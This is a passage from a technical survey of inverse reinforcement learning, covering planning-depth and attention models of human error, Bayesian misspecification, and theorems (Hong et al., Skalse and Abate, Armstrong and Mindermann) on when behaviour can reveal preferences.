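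*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) instead represents a shorter planning horizon as a smaller discount factor, which has no cut-off.

Kim and colleagues tested the models on maps and traffic scenarios they had kept out of training. They scored each model by how often its most probable action was the one the person took.

| Model | Crossing the road | Driving |
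|---|---|---|
| Standard method, no depth limit | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One fixed depth | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Mix of depths, fixed within each episode | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| Mix of depths that varies with the state | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Direct imitation, no utility function | 0.689 | 0.794 |

For the pedestrians, most of the improvement over the standard method came from using one fixed planning depth. For the drivers, about half of it came from letting the depth vary with the state. The fixed-depth model also drops a term from the standard method that shifts utility between states, so limited depth may not account for all of the fixed-depth model's improvement.

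Direct imitation still predicted people's actions best, though in the driving task a simple rule based on the time until a collision did as well. Neither method infers what people want. Kim and colleagues' model does, and in these tasks modelling foresight improved the predictions without greatly changing the inferred preferences. The model's inferred utilities correlated with the standard method's at about 0.75 for crossing the road and 0.86 for driving, nearly as closely as those from two training runs of the same method.

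It is less clear that the router measures how far people think ahead. Kim and colleagues train it to match people's actions, so it may choose a policy because its actions fit, whatever the person was thinking. They looked for independent evidence in questionnaires. Pedestrians whose inferred depth varied more tended to be less anxious (a correlation of −0.30), but this was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for task scores. In driving, more impulsive people showed a larger change in depth near another car (0.42 after the same adjustment), but estimates of that change were only weakly reproducible between training runs. Kim and colleagues suggest a better test would be to put the same person under time pressure and see whether the inferred depth changes.

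### Planning with part of the scene

Someone can plan many steps ahead and still overlook a hazard right in front of them. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models a person who plans perfectly, but in a simplified version of the world that contains only some of the objects. For example, a driver overtaking on a highway needs to think about the car ahead and any car in the passing lane, but can safely ignore one parked by the roadside.

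The person chooses a set of objects C at the start, with probability

P(C) ∝ exp(V(C) − |C| + H(C))

V(C) is the utility the person would actually get by following a plan that considers only the objects in C. |C| is the number of those objects, which represents the mental effort of tracking them. H(C) represents habits of attention. It adds a weight λ for each object of a given type, so a negative λ for ice means the person tends to overlook ice.

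Adding a patch of ice to the set multiplies the set's odds by exp(gain − 1 + λ), where the gain is the increase in the resulting plan's utility. With λ = −10, a driver will almost certainly overlook a patch if the gain from noticing it is only 4, and almost certainly notice it if the gain is 30. In Banerjee and colleagues' example, a driver with λ = −10 drives over the first of two ice patches but avoids the second, while a driver with λ = −100 drives over both and risks sliding into parked cars.

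They simulated 1,000 drivers with different habits and tried to infer each driver's three weights from 125 drives. The method recovered the weights for ice and traffic cones well, but the weight for parked cars less accurately. A crash carries a penalty of 100 units, so even a driver with a strong tendency to ignore parked cars will notice one that is in the way. If the car isn't in the way, noticing it doesn't change the route. Routes therefore provide less evidence of a habit when the consequences of inattention are serious.

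Banerjee and colleagues also checked whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could explain an inattentive driver by inferring that the driver likes ice. They gave the method the driver's true utility function and let it add a bonus for driving on ice, add noise and change the discount factor. The best fit was poor. The fitted driver was more erratic than the real one and sometimes failed to reach the goal. It also mostly crossed one of the two ice patches, whereas the real driver crossed both about equally often.

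A larger test placed 215 simulated drivers in ten traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company, where the surrounding cars followed the paths of real vehicles. With 12 minutes of driving from each driver, the method could reliably recover which kinds of moving vehicle they tended to notice. The observer knew the drivers' utility function in advance. The experiments therefore show that habits of attention can be inferred when preferences are known, and Banerjee and colleagues leave inferring both together to future work.

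### What each limit predicts

Suppose a driver often meets ice on the same road. With a fixed planning depth of five steps, the driver starts to react when the ice is five steps away, whether traffic is light or heavy. The driver doesn't notice the ice sooner if it is more dangerous. If the planning depth varies, the driver reacts at different distances on different days, and the observer should be able to link the distance to something about the situation, such as time pressure or nearby cars. A driver who has left the ice out of the plan doesn't react to it at any distance, but is more likely to include the ice in the plan when it is more dangerous.

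A search budget limits the number of states a person examines instead of the number of steps they look ahead. On a road with no turnings, 38 states are enough to look 38 steps ahead. If every step offers two new choices and the person examines all of them, the same budget covers only four full steps. The model therefore also predicts that someone who always thinks equally hard can seem far-sighted on a simple road and short-sighted on a complicated one.

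In many situations, people's choices can't distinguish these models. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) found that a model looking one move ahead fits people's play slightly better than one looking three moves ahead, but the difference largely disappears near the end of a game. Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) found in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* that choices in a decision tree two levels deep don't reveal whether someone plans one, two or three steps ahead, but choices in deeper trees do.

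## What happens when every candidate model is wrong?

A real driver may look a few steps ahead, overlook some of the ice and be thinking about a phone call. No model family described so far includes that combination, and any family an observer can write down will probably omit something about real people. When the true decision process is not in the model family, the problem is called misspecification. Bayes' rule does not reveal this problem, because it makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1 however badly every candidate fits.

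### Settling on the closest candidate

Suppose Omar prefers the café and plans every lunch in advance, so temptation plays no part. On six days in ten, he gives in to a colleague who insists on doughnuts. The observer doesn't know about the colleague and considers only models of a noisy chooser and a tempted chooser. For choices made in advance, both models predict doughnuts with probability 0.1 if Omar prefers the café and 0.9 if he prefers doughnuts. He actually chooses doughnuts with probability 0.6, which matches neither prediction.

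The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a candidate's predictions are from the truth:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) × ln[p(x)/q(x)]

Here p(x) is the real probability of choice x, and q(x) is the probability that the candidate gives it. The divergence is zero if the two always match. Otherwise it is how much lower the candidate's log-likelihood is than the truth's, averaged over choices. For Omar's lunches it is 0.75 for the candidate in which he prefers the café and 0.31 for the one in which he prefers doughnuts. The difference is 0.44, so each lunch multiplies the odds of the wrong preference by about e^0.44, or 1.55, on average. After ten lunches, six of them doughnuts, the odds are 81 to one. After 100 lunches in the same proportions they are about 10¹⁹ to one, even though the winning candidate predicted 90 doughnut lunches and the observer saw 60.

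Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved that this happens quite generally. As independent observations accumulate, the posterior concentrates around the candidate with the smallest divergence from the truth, if the prior gives enough weight to candidates near it and the family isn't too complex. For a finite list of candidates, *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives simpler conditions: every divergence is finite, one candidate is closest, and every candidate has some prior probability. Closeness here is about predictions, so the closest candidate can still have the wrong preferences, as it does for Omar.

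If Omar met his colleague on exactly half of all days, the two preferences would be equally close to the truth. Each lunch would multiply or divide the odds by 9. After 100 lunches, one kind of lunch would outnumber the other by about eight on average, and a lead of eight means odds of 43 million to one. Later lunches could reverse the lead, so the observer might be almost certain of one preference in spring and of the other in autumn. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that a posterior confined to several candidates may never converge.

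The posterior can also misstate the uncertainty about which candidate is closest. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) gives the example of estimating an average while assuming the measurements have a standard deviation of 1. If the real standard deviation is 3, a 95 per cent interval contains the true average only about 49 per cent of the time. If the real standard deviation is less than 1, the interval is wider than necessary.

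Which candidate comes closest depends on the situations the observer sees. For example, the observer who knew only the noisy model could reach either conclusion about the tempted Omar, depending on how often he was beside the doughnut shop. An assistant's own actions can change which situations it sees. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) studies learners whose actions affect their data, and finds that the posterior concentrates on the candidates that are closest given the mix of actions so far. An assistant that books Omar's lunches in advance could reach a different view of his tastes from one that waits until he is at the shop door.

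Human behaviour fits the assumptions of these theorems only loosely. Most of them require every observation to come from the same distribution, but people choose in many different situations. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) discusses a preliminary extension to observations from different distributions. People also change as they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on modelling human error assumed a fixed policy, which excludes someone still finding out what is good on a new menu.

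A wrong model can still give the right answer to the question of interest. When statisticians fit a curve through scattered points, they often assume that the errors follow a normal distribution. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that the posterior can converge to the right curve even if the errors aren't normal. Someone inferring preferences might similarly hope that a poor model of people's mistakes would distort only the estimated noise, not the estimated preferences.

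### Wrong models of biased people

That hope fails for many systematic biases. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated biased people by altering the Bellman equation, then gave the observer a noisy-rational model of them, with β = 10. The observer's inferences could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. Whether the observer had the right model mattered far more than which bias the person had. Using the wrong model also seriously harmed inference in the driving simulation.

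Log loss heavily penalises confident mistakes, so evidence can make an observer's score worse than the prior's 4.16. An observer who gives 99.9 per cent probability to one wrong utility function out of 64, and divides the remaining 0.1 per cent equally among the other 63, scores 11.05.

A short planning horizon produces this kind of mistake on the icy grid, which has one prize at the top and another at the bottom. The simulated person plans at most four steps ahead, too few to reach the top prize, so they walk to the bottom one. They would take the same route even if the top prize were worth much more to them. An observer who assumes the person is noisily rational concludes that the bottom prize is worth nearly as much as the top one, because a noisily rational person would take this route only if it were.

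The noisy-rational observer in these tests used one fixed, rather high value of β. At β = 0 it would have treated all behaviour as random and kept its prior, so with a well-chosen low value it could have done at least as well as the prior. A low β limits the damage from a wrong model by making the observer learn less from behaviour. The tests therefore show the danger of being confident in the wrong model more than they show a defect in every noisy-rational model.

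Chan and colleagues also tested models that were only partly wrong. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but assumed the wrong strength did much better than the noisy-rational observer. Assuming a slightly wrong type of bias also gave better inferences than assuming noisy rationality, both when the simulated people had a short horizon and the observer assumed a low discount factor, and when the two were swapped. These results are encouraging, but the two kinds of short-sightedness are very similar, and the noisy-rational observer sometimes did poorly enough to be easy to beat.

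### When small errors stay small

Many of the biases in those tests were strong, but Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether a nearly correct decision model gives nearly correct preferences. They study maximum likelihood, which picks the single utility function that makes the observed behaviour most probable. With enough data, the posterior usually concentrates on that same function, even when the model is misspecified, as Kleijn and van der Vaart note. Hong and colleagues measure error in the decision model by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and error in preferences by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters of the utility function.

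A nearly correct model can provably fail badly when actions lie on a continuous scale. For any decision model, any set of observed actions and any tolerance, there is a possible person who stays within that tolerance of the model in every state and under every utility function. Yet the observer's squared error about this person is more than half the largest possible.

Hong and colleagues show how a model that describes behaviour almost perfectly can still lead to a badly wrong inference about preferences. In a simplified version of their example, someone sets a dial anywhere from 0 to 1, and people with a high θ like high settings. The observer sees a single setting, 0.97, and infers a high θ. But the person's θ is close to zero, and they have a bias that makes settings within a tiny interval around 0.97 a billion times more likely than the model predicts. If the interval is narrow enough,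 they still almost never choose a setting inside it, so the model remains almost perfectly accurate for their behaviour as a whole. The one observation happens to fall inside the interval. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to affect exactly the actions that the observer sees.

They then prove a more hopeful result:

expected squared error ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

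The average is over the states the person visits. The number c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity, which means that if we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against a parameter of the utility function, the curve must have a single peak and bend downwards everywhere by at least c.

With unlimited data, the observer picks the utility function that fits best under its wrong model. The true function fits worse by at most D per choice, where D is the divergence between the person's real behaviour and what the model predicts for the true function. Because of the bend, a function at distance d from the best-fitting one must fit worse by at least cd²/2. So for the true function, cd²/2 is at most D, which gives the bound d² ≤ 2D/c.

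The strength of this guarantee depends on c. For a noisily rational choice between two options with β = 2, c is about 0.42 if the difference in utility is never more than 1, and a divergence of 0.01 allows an error of at most 0.22. If the difference can be as large as 3, c falls to about 0.01 and the same divergence allows an error of up to 1.4. When one option is much better, people almost always choose it, so their choices provide little information about how much better it is, and a small mistake in the model can change the estimate a lot.

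Strong log-concavity also means that an action can't become less attractive as a parameter rises and then more attractive again. Hong and colleagues argue that this is often natural, since someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. But they give a simple navigation problem in which moving up is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Moving up is the best action when θ is low or high, but not in between. An observer who sees the person move up has two very different explanations, and a slight error in the model could determine which one the observer favors.

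Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence itself for two biases: false beliefs about transitions and a wrong discount factor. Both bounds grow in proportion to the size of the bias, but they can be very loose. With four actions, utilities of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound on the divergence is about 133, which allows almost any difference in behaviour.

In every case tested, a small divergence in behaviour went with a small error in the inferred utility, which is better than such bounds would suggest. On three small grids, simulated people could head for a distant goal past lava or stop at a nearer, less valuable place. Some underestimated the chance of slipping, and others were short-sighted. In Lunar Lander, the observer had to infer where a player wanted to land. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the thrusters pushed the craft sideways, and others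 had not finished learning the game.

For the test on human data, Hong and colleagues collected games from ten people and trained a program to imitate them as a group. The players generally failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers then gave the observer a series of models, ranging from a nearly optimal player to the imitation itself. The error in the inferred landing place fell as the models came closer to the imitation.

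This shows that realistic mistakes need not produce the disaster of the dial example. But the observer's models moved in a straight line towards the right answer, whereas a new psychological theory may fix one mistake and introduce another. The imitation also merged ten people into one, and in all these experiments the observer had to infer only one number.

### When small errors become large

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow the utility function to be almost anything. They assume the observer has unlimited data and ask whether the utility function it infers would be good enough to act on. Their strict standard requires the inferred function to rank all policies in the same order as the true one, while a more lenient standard requires only that the two functions agree on which policies are best. A decision model is robust to a particular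 departure from its assumptions if the observer always meets the standard, whatever the person's true utility function.

The models examined are perfect maximisation, noisy rationality and maximum causal entropy. Maximum causal entropy is closely related to noisy rationality and assumes that the person values keeping their choices random.

| Observer's model | What it tolerates if only the best policies matter | What it tolerates if the whole ranking matters |
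|---|---|---|
| Perfect maximisation | Nothing | Nothing |
| Noisy rationality | Any behaviour in which every action is possible and the best actions are the most common | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some departures, with no simple description | A wrong amount of noise |

Suppose three meals are worth 3, 2 and 0 to Ruth, and she chooses them 60, 20 and 20 per cent of the time. These frequencies don't fit the exponential formula for any β. An observer who assumes noisy rationality still identifies her favourite, but wrongly concludes that the other two are equally good. This error matters only when her favourite is sold out and the observer has to choose between the other two. Omar's choices violate even the more lenient assumption that the most common choice is the best one, because at the door of the doughnut shop he gives in to temptation more often than not.

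None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities under either standard. In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate supposed that a slightly wrong discount factor would lead to a slightly wrong ranking, but left the question for later. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they found that this is not guaranteed.

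The later paper replaces the two standards with a distance between utility functions. To calculate it, Skalse and Abate remove differences that cannot affect the ranking of policies, rescale both functions to the same size and measure how far apart they are. The distance is 0 if the functions rank all policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 for most unrelated pairs. The distance also sets an upper bound on the utility a person could lose if an assistant acted on one function instead of the other.

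A simple example illustrates a version of their argument about discounting. Suppose a person's discount factor is 0.95, and we add 95 to the utility of entering some state and subtract 100 from the utility of leaving it one step later. The person's behaviour doesn't change, since 95 − 0.95 × 100 = 0, so an observer reaches the same conclusion either way. But if the observer plans with a discount factor of 0.94, the change makes passing through that state worth 1 more. Multiplying both amounts by 1,000 makes it worth 1,000 more, which may outweigh everything else the person cares about. Reversing the signs makes it worth 1,000 less, again without affecting behaviour. The observer therefore draws the same conclusion about two people whose rankings are nearly opposite at its own discount factor, so it must be badly wrong about at least one of them. The argument works however close the two discount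 factors are, because the amounts can be as large as we like.

Wrong transition probabilities cause a similar problem. Suppose a person who steps right on a grid is equally likely to land directly to the right or on either of the squares diagonally ahead. One person gets 1 unit of utility from each outcome. Another gets −1 from landing directly to the right and 2 from landing on either diagonal square, which also averages 1, so the two behave identically on this grid. If people always landed where they aimed, as an observer might wrongly assume, stepping right would give the first person 1 and the second −1, and they would have opposite preferences about it.

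Skalse and Abate also prove that no decision model in which behaviour changes smoothly with utility is robust to small errors in the observed policy. With β = 2, Ruth chooses soup 50.5 per cent of the time if it is worth 0.01 more to her than noodles, and 49.5 per cent of the time if it is worth 0.01 less. These policies are almost the same, but they come from opposite rankings. Excluding people with very weak preferences doesn't restore the guarantee, because large utilities, like the 95 and the 100, can cancel out and leave only a tiny difference.

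Skalse and Abate conclude from these results that mild misspecification can lead to very large errors, and that people should treat inferred preferences with caution and examine them before relying on them. They describe their analysis as a worst case, in which a single bad pair of utility functions is enough to break the guarantee. Few people gain thousands of units of utility from entering a room and lose them again on leaving it, but a flexible learning algorithm may still infer preferences like these because the observed behaviour provides no evidence against them.

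### Reconciling the theorems

The two groups' theorems can all be true because they concern different problems.

| | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate |
|---|---|---|
| Possible utility functions | A family in which the data single out one function | Any, in the main results |
| Error in preferences | Squared distance between parameters | Difference in the ranking of policies |
| Guarantee | On average over sets of data | For every possible utility function |

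Someone with a discount factor of 0.95 behaves the same whether we multiply the amounts of 95 and 100 by 1, by 1,000 or by zero, so the likelihood is completely flat in that direction. With no curvature, c is zero, so Hong and colleagues' bound doesn't apply. Their assumptions exclude the cases on which Skalse and Abate's theorem about discounting depends. Hong and colleagues treat this ambiguity, which can remain even when the decision model is right, as a separate problem. Skalse and Abate reply that it arises in most real applications, so a guarantee that assumes it is absent has limited use.

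The groups can also disagree about whether an observer has made a mistake. If soup is worth 0.01 less than noodles to Ruth and the observer infers that it is worth 0.01 more, Hong and colleagues count a tiny error, while Skalse and Abate count the largest possible one. Ruth would lose almost nothing if an assistant acted on that inference, unless she chooses each dish about equally often because she is erratic rather than because she hardly cares which she gets. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a wrong β only rescales the inferred utilities, so in that case Hong and colleagues could count a large error where Skalse and Abate would count none.

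Skalse and Abate also describe exactly which departures from noisy rationality are safe. The person must act as the model says someone with a slightly different utility function would act. The 2026 paper makes a similar assumption and finds that the inferred preferences then carry over to new environments about as well as the person's own behaviour does, apart from the usual error from limited data. Mild loss aversion might qualify, since it amounts to a change in the utilities. Omar's change of mind at the shop door is harder to fit, because under exponential discounting no single utility function explains both his plans and his purchases.

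*Supervised Reward Inference* cites both groups when it describes preference inference as "highly brittle", but Hong and colleagues also identified conditions under which it is less so. If the observer has to learn only a few numbers, such as where someone wants to land, and behaviour responds clearly to each of them, a better decision model should usually improve the answer. If the utility function is unrestricted, the observer also needs some independent reason to rule out strange preferences. Skalse and Abate accept that such restrictions can help. For example, if only one transition has any utility, a wrong discount factor can't change which policies are best. But the observer then has to be right about the restriction. A short list of utility functions doesn't make a badly wrong decision model safe either, since Chan and colleagues found serious errors with only 64.

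### Options the person never had

An observer can have the right model of how someone chooses and still be wrong about what they were choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging, without noticing that the shop also sells a cheaper, larger packet. An observer who thinks the shopper compared the two will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

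If the shopper saw only the flashy packet, they would have bought it whatever their preference, so the purchase is no evidence of which packet they prefer. But if the observer assumes that the shopper saw both, with β = 2 and a utility difference of 1, the purchase multiplies the odds that the shopper prefers the flashy packet by 7.4, just as each of Ruth's orders did for noodles.

Freedman and colleagues simulated this kind of error on four grids containing lava and a goal. The simulated person showed the observer the best route from their own list of routes, while the observer assumed a different list. Regret is the utility lost compared with an observer who knew the person's real options, so negative regret is a gain.

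| Whose list has routes that the other's lacks | Could the person choose the best route? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| The person's | Yes | 0.04 |
| The observer's | Yes | −0.04 |
| Both | Yes | −0.001 |
| The observer's | No | 0.23 |
| Both | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the averages depend on a minority of trials. In the last row, a single trial with a regret of 24.7 accounts for about half of the total. The worst errors occur there because the person's choice can be the worst route on the observer's list. In one example, the person has only two routes, both long and full of lava, and chooses the slightly better one. The observer's list includes shorter routes with less lava, so the observer concludes that the person likes long routes through lava.

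Swapping the two lists in the first row gives the second row, and turns a harmful mistake into an equally helpful one. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if each pair of lists is as likely as its reverse and the person would make the same choice from either list. Real mistakes are unlikely to be this balanced, because people often overlook options that an observer can see, and the option they overlook may be the best one.

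In a more realistic test, the simulated person took the word "goal" to mean that every route had to end there, and so never considered avoiding the lava by not reaching the goal. The observer wrongly assumed that the person had considered such a route and rejected it, and this error alone produced a regret of 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the observer a long list of options, since this makes the disastrous last row less likely. But a list can also be too long, as it was for the observer of the peanut shopper. An observer can also treat the list as unknown. If it thinks there is an even chance that the shopper never noticed the cheaper packet, the purchase multiplies the odds that they prefer the flashy one by 1.7 instead of 7.4.

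## Can behaviour alone separate preferences from errors?

Including every possible decision model would avoid misspecification, because the true model would be among them. But any behaviour would then be compatible with any preferences, so further observation wouldn't help an observer infer what a person prefers.

### Any preference fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann set out this argument in 2017. They made the observer's job as easy as possible by assuming that the observer already knows the person's whole policy and how the world responds. The observer only has to split the policy into a utility function and a decision model, which turns a utility function into a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a pair compatible if it produces the person's policy.

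Their first theorem is that for every policy and every utility function, some decision model produces that policy from that utility function. The one-line proof is to choose a decision model that produces the policy whatever utility function it is given. If Ruth always orders soup, we can suppose that she loathes soup, as long as we also suppose that she orders it regardless of what she likes. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out any preference.

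The formula for marginalising over decision models shows what is missing:

P(policy | U) = Σ P(policy | U, m) × P(m)

Computing the sum requires P(m), the prior over decision models, which cannot be derived from the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be.

Some ambiguity remains even when people are perfectly rational, but it is less serious. The scale of their utilities doesn't affect how they rank options, and watching them in enough different environments can settle most other questions, though more environments may not help if people are irrational.

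An assistant can't avoid the problem by acting cautiously either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the assistant does, its loss under some utility function is at least half the largest possible loss. The proof uses the utility function with the widest gap between its best and worst policies. If the assistant's policy is nearer the worst, it loses at least half that gap. If it is nearer the best, reversing the sign of every utility swaps the best and worst policies, so the assistant loses at least half the gap under the reversed function. For example, if a lunch is worth 1 to Omar when it is his favourite and −1 otherwise, booking the café risks a loss of 2, while tossing a coin has an expected loss of 1 whichever lunch he prefers.

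In NeurIPS's reviews of the paper (2018), one reviewer found little new in this part and recommended more emphasis on the argument about simplicity.

### Omar's mirror image

Omar bought doughnuts twice while beside the shop and chose the café once in advance. An observer who considered two types of chooser, noisy and tempted, put the probability that he prefers the café at 0.78. Now suppose the observer adds a mirror image of each type, which acts as the original would with the opposite preference, and gives all eight combinations of type and preference the same prior.

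| Hypothesis | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy, prefers café | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Noisy, prefers doughnuts | 0.081 | 0.054 |
| Tempted, prefers café | 0.576 | 0.386 |
| Tempted, prefers doughnuts | 0.081 | 0.054 |
| Mirrored noisy, prefers café | 0.081 | 0.054 |
| Mirrored noisy, prefers doughnuts | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Mirrored tempted, prefers café | 0.081 | 0.054 |
| Mirrored tempted, prefers doughnuts | 0.576 | 0.386 |

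The four café rows add up to 0.5 and will continue to do so whatever Omar eats next, because every hypothesis is paired with another that has the opposite preference and predicts identical behaviour. The observer's predictions are exactly as good as before (it still expects him to choose the café in advance with probability 0.73), so checking them would never reveal the problem.

The conclusion depends on the prior. If the observer gives the mirror images a total prior of 1 per cent instead of 50, the probability that Omar prefers the café is 0.78 again. Observing more meals could raise that probability to 0.99 but no further.

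*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by a co-author of the 2017 argument, compares such twins to general relativity and a theory that invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation can change the relative odds of the two theories. A physicist can ignore the difference because both theories make the same predictions, but an assistant has to choose whether to buy a café lunch or doughnuts.

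A reader's comment on the post gives a less contrived example. People drink coffee, though some may wish they didn't need it. They avoid heroin, though someone who tried it might then act as if they wanted more. A theory that treats drinking coffee as the mistake can predict the same behaviour as one that treats avoiding heroin as the mistake.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a general version of this point. Suppose two possible worlds produce the same records but require different actions. For any method based only on the records, the probabilities of choosing correctly in each world add up to at most 1, so the method is wrong at least half the time in at least one world. The paper adds that reliable statements of preference, interventions or justified limits on the possible worlds could distinguish the two.

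Asking Omar which lunch he prefers isn't enough to identify his preference, because his answer is also behaviour. A mirrored Omar who prefers doughnuts could say he prefers the café. To infer preferences from his answers, the observer has to assume they are reliable.

### Why simplicity does not help

Most people would dismiss the angels by Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are more likely, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that the usual formal version of it favours some absurd explanations of behaviour. This version measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and halves the prior probability for each extra bit. Three of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, which they call degenerate, are compatible with any policy.

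| Decision model | Utility function | Explanation of why Ruth always orders soup |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner: follows the policy whatever the utilities are | Zero everywhere | She wants nothing and orders soup by reflex |
| Greedy planner: takes the action with the highest immediate utility | 1 for the action in the policy, 0 for others | All she wants is to perform the act of ordering soup |
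| Anti-greedy planner: takes the action with the lowest immediate utility | −1 for the action in the policy, 0 for others | She hates ordering soup and always does what she hates most |

The proof that these degenerate pairs are simple has two steps. First, a program that produces any compatible pair needs only a short addition, which runs the decision model on the utility function, to produce the policy. Second, a program that produces the policy needs only a few more instructions to build each degenerate pair. Each degenerate pair therefore takes at most c more bits to describe than the simplest compatible pair, where c is the combined length of the two additions.

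A similar argument applies to reversed preferences. We can take whatever pair correctly describes Ruth, change the sign of every utility, and have the decision model change the signs back before using them. The two changes cancel out, so the behaviour is the same, and the new pair is at most c bits longer.

These results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct description of Ruth is the one-character program "0" and every other description is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore prove their results for languages in which the necessary operations, such as changing a sign or finding a maximum, take at most c bits. They call a language reasonable if c is intuitively low, but give no threshold.

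The size of c matters because ten extra bits would reduce the prior by a factor of 1,024, enough to favour Ruth's real preferences over their reversal. One of the NeurIPS reviewers complained that a similar constant in the draft could be large, and asked for an upper bound. But reversing the preferences may add no bits at all. Many languages have equally short instructions for finding the highest and the lowest value, and "soup 1, noodles 0" is the same length as "soup 0, noodles 1". If some language did need ten more bits for the reversal, the difference would come from its notation and would be a poor reason to believe that Ruth likes soup.

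Other measures of simplicity have the same weakness. Counting running time as well as length doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy. Limiting the complexity of only the utility function or only the decision model doesn't help, because in each degenerate pair one of the two is almost as simple as possible. Requiring the two to be equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but a mixture that uses the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy planner in others could still meet this requirement.

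### The part without a proof

For a simplicity prior to prefer the degenerate pairs, the reasonable pair must also be noticeably more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is. By "reasonable" they mean compatible with human judgements about rationality, and they point out that a formal definition would probably solve the whole problem.

There are three arguments that separating preferences from errors is complex. First, human biases contain a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full description of this bias would have to specify why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how it differs from person to person. Second, judgements about rationality vary. In one study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people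 disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Choosing one way to separate preferences from errors therefore requires information about whose judgement to use. Third, people have long searched for a simple method without finding one.

The first argument is weak on its own, because the policy contains the same detail. Anything that predicts what people will pay for chocolate already includes the size of the bias. What matters is how much information the observer must add to the policy to get the reasonable pair:

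complexity of pair ≈ complexity of policy + length of instructions for finding the pair from the policy's shortest program

The last term could be small. If the shortest program for Ruth's behaviour stores her tastes and plans with them, a few instructions might extract both. A simplicity prior would then rate the reasonable pair about as highly as the degenerate ones. The third argument doesn't exclude this, since people also searched for a very long time before they found simple laws of motion. The second argument is the most relevant because it concerns information that the policy lacks. But its evidence comes from difficult cases, and people who disagree about the Allais paradox may still agree that Ruth likes soup.

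Even if the conjecture is false, the result about reversed preferences still holds. A simplicity prior that favoured the reasonable pair would give nearly the same weight to its opposite, so the observer couldn't infer what Ruth wants from simplicity alone.

### Why better predictions are not enough

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion in 2015 by considering how the inferred preferences would be used. An assistant can match a person by copying them. To do better, it has to know which parts of their behaviour to keep and which to correct, and that information comes from the model of their errors. Christiano therefore regarded the error model as the main part of the problem.

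Researchers normally improve a model by making it predict more accurately, but this can't show which of two error models is right if both predict the same behaviour and they disagree only about which of Omar's purchases were mistakes. A perfectly accurate model would predict every doughnut he buys at the shop door, including any he buys by mistake. Accuracy can still rule out an error model that predicts the wrong behaviour. If Omar kept choosing the café in advance, for example, it would rule out the models of an observer who considered only noisy choosers.

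Christiano illustrated the difficulty with an easy version of the task, in which the observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do after any series of observations. The observer has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants, and Christiano considered even this problem wide open. He thought simple error models had been good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but probably would not be good enough for designing a city or running a company.

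### What extra assumptions can do

People constantly judge what others want and when others have made a mistake, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that, since the theorem applies to human observers too, this agreement must come from shared assumptions that people didn't learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they include a view of what counts as approximately rational.

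Several such assumptions seem natural. The table tests each against the degenerate explanations and against reversed preferences.

| Assumption | Wants nothing, acts by reflex | Wants only to do what they do | Reversed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| People choose nearly as well as possible | Fits | Fits | Fails |
| People decide in the same way in every task | Fails if behaviour changes with the goal | Fits | Fits |
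| The same, with preferences known in some tasks | Fails | Fails if people plan ahead in those tasks | Fails |
| People use limited thinking time sensibly | Unlikely if they think hard | Fits, unless utility functions are also limited | Unlikely |

If we assume that people choose nearly as well as possible, we can rule out reversed preferences, because someone with those preferences would be choosing very badly. We can't rule out the first two explanations, because Ruth cannot choose badly if she wants nothing, and she always succeeds if all she wants is to act as she does.

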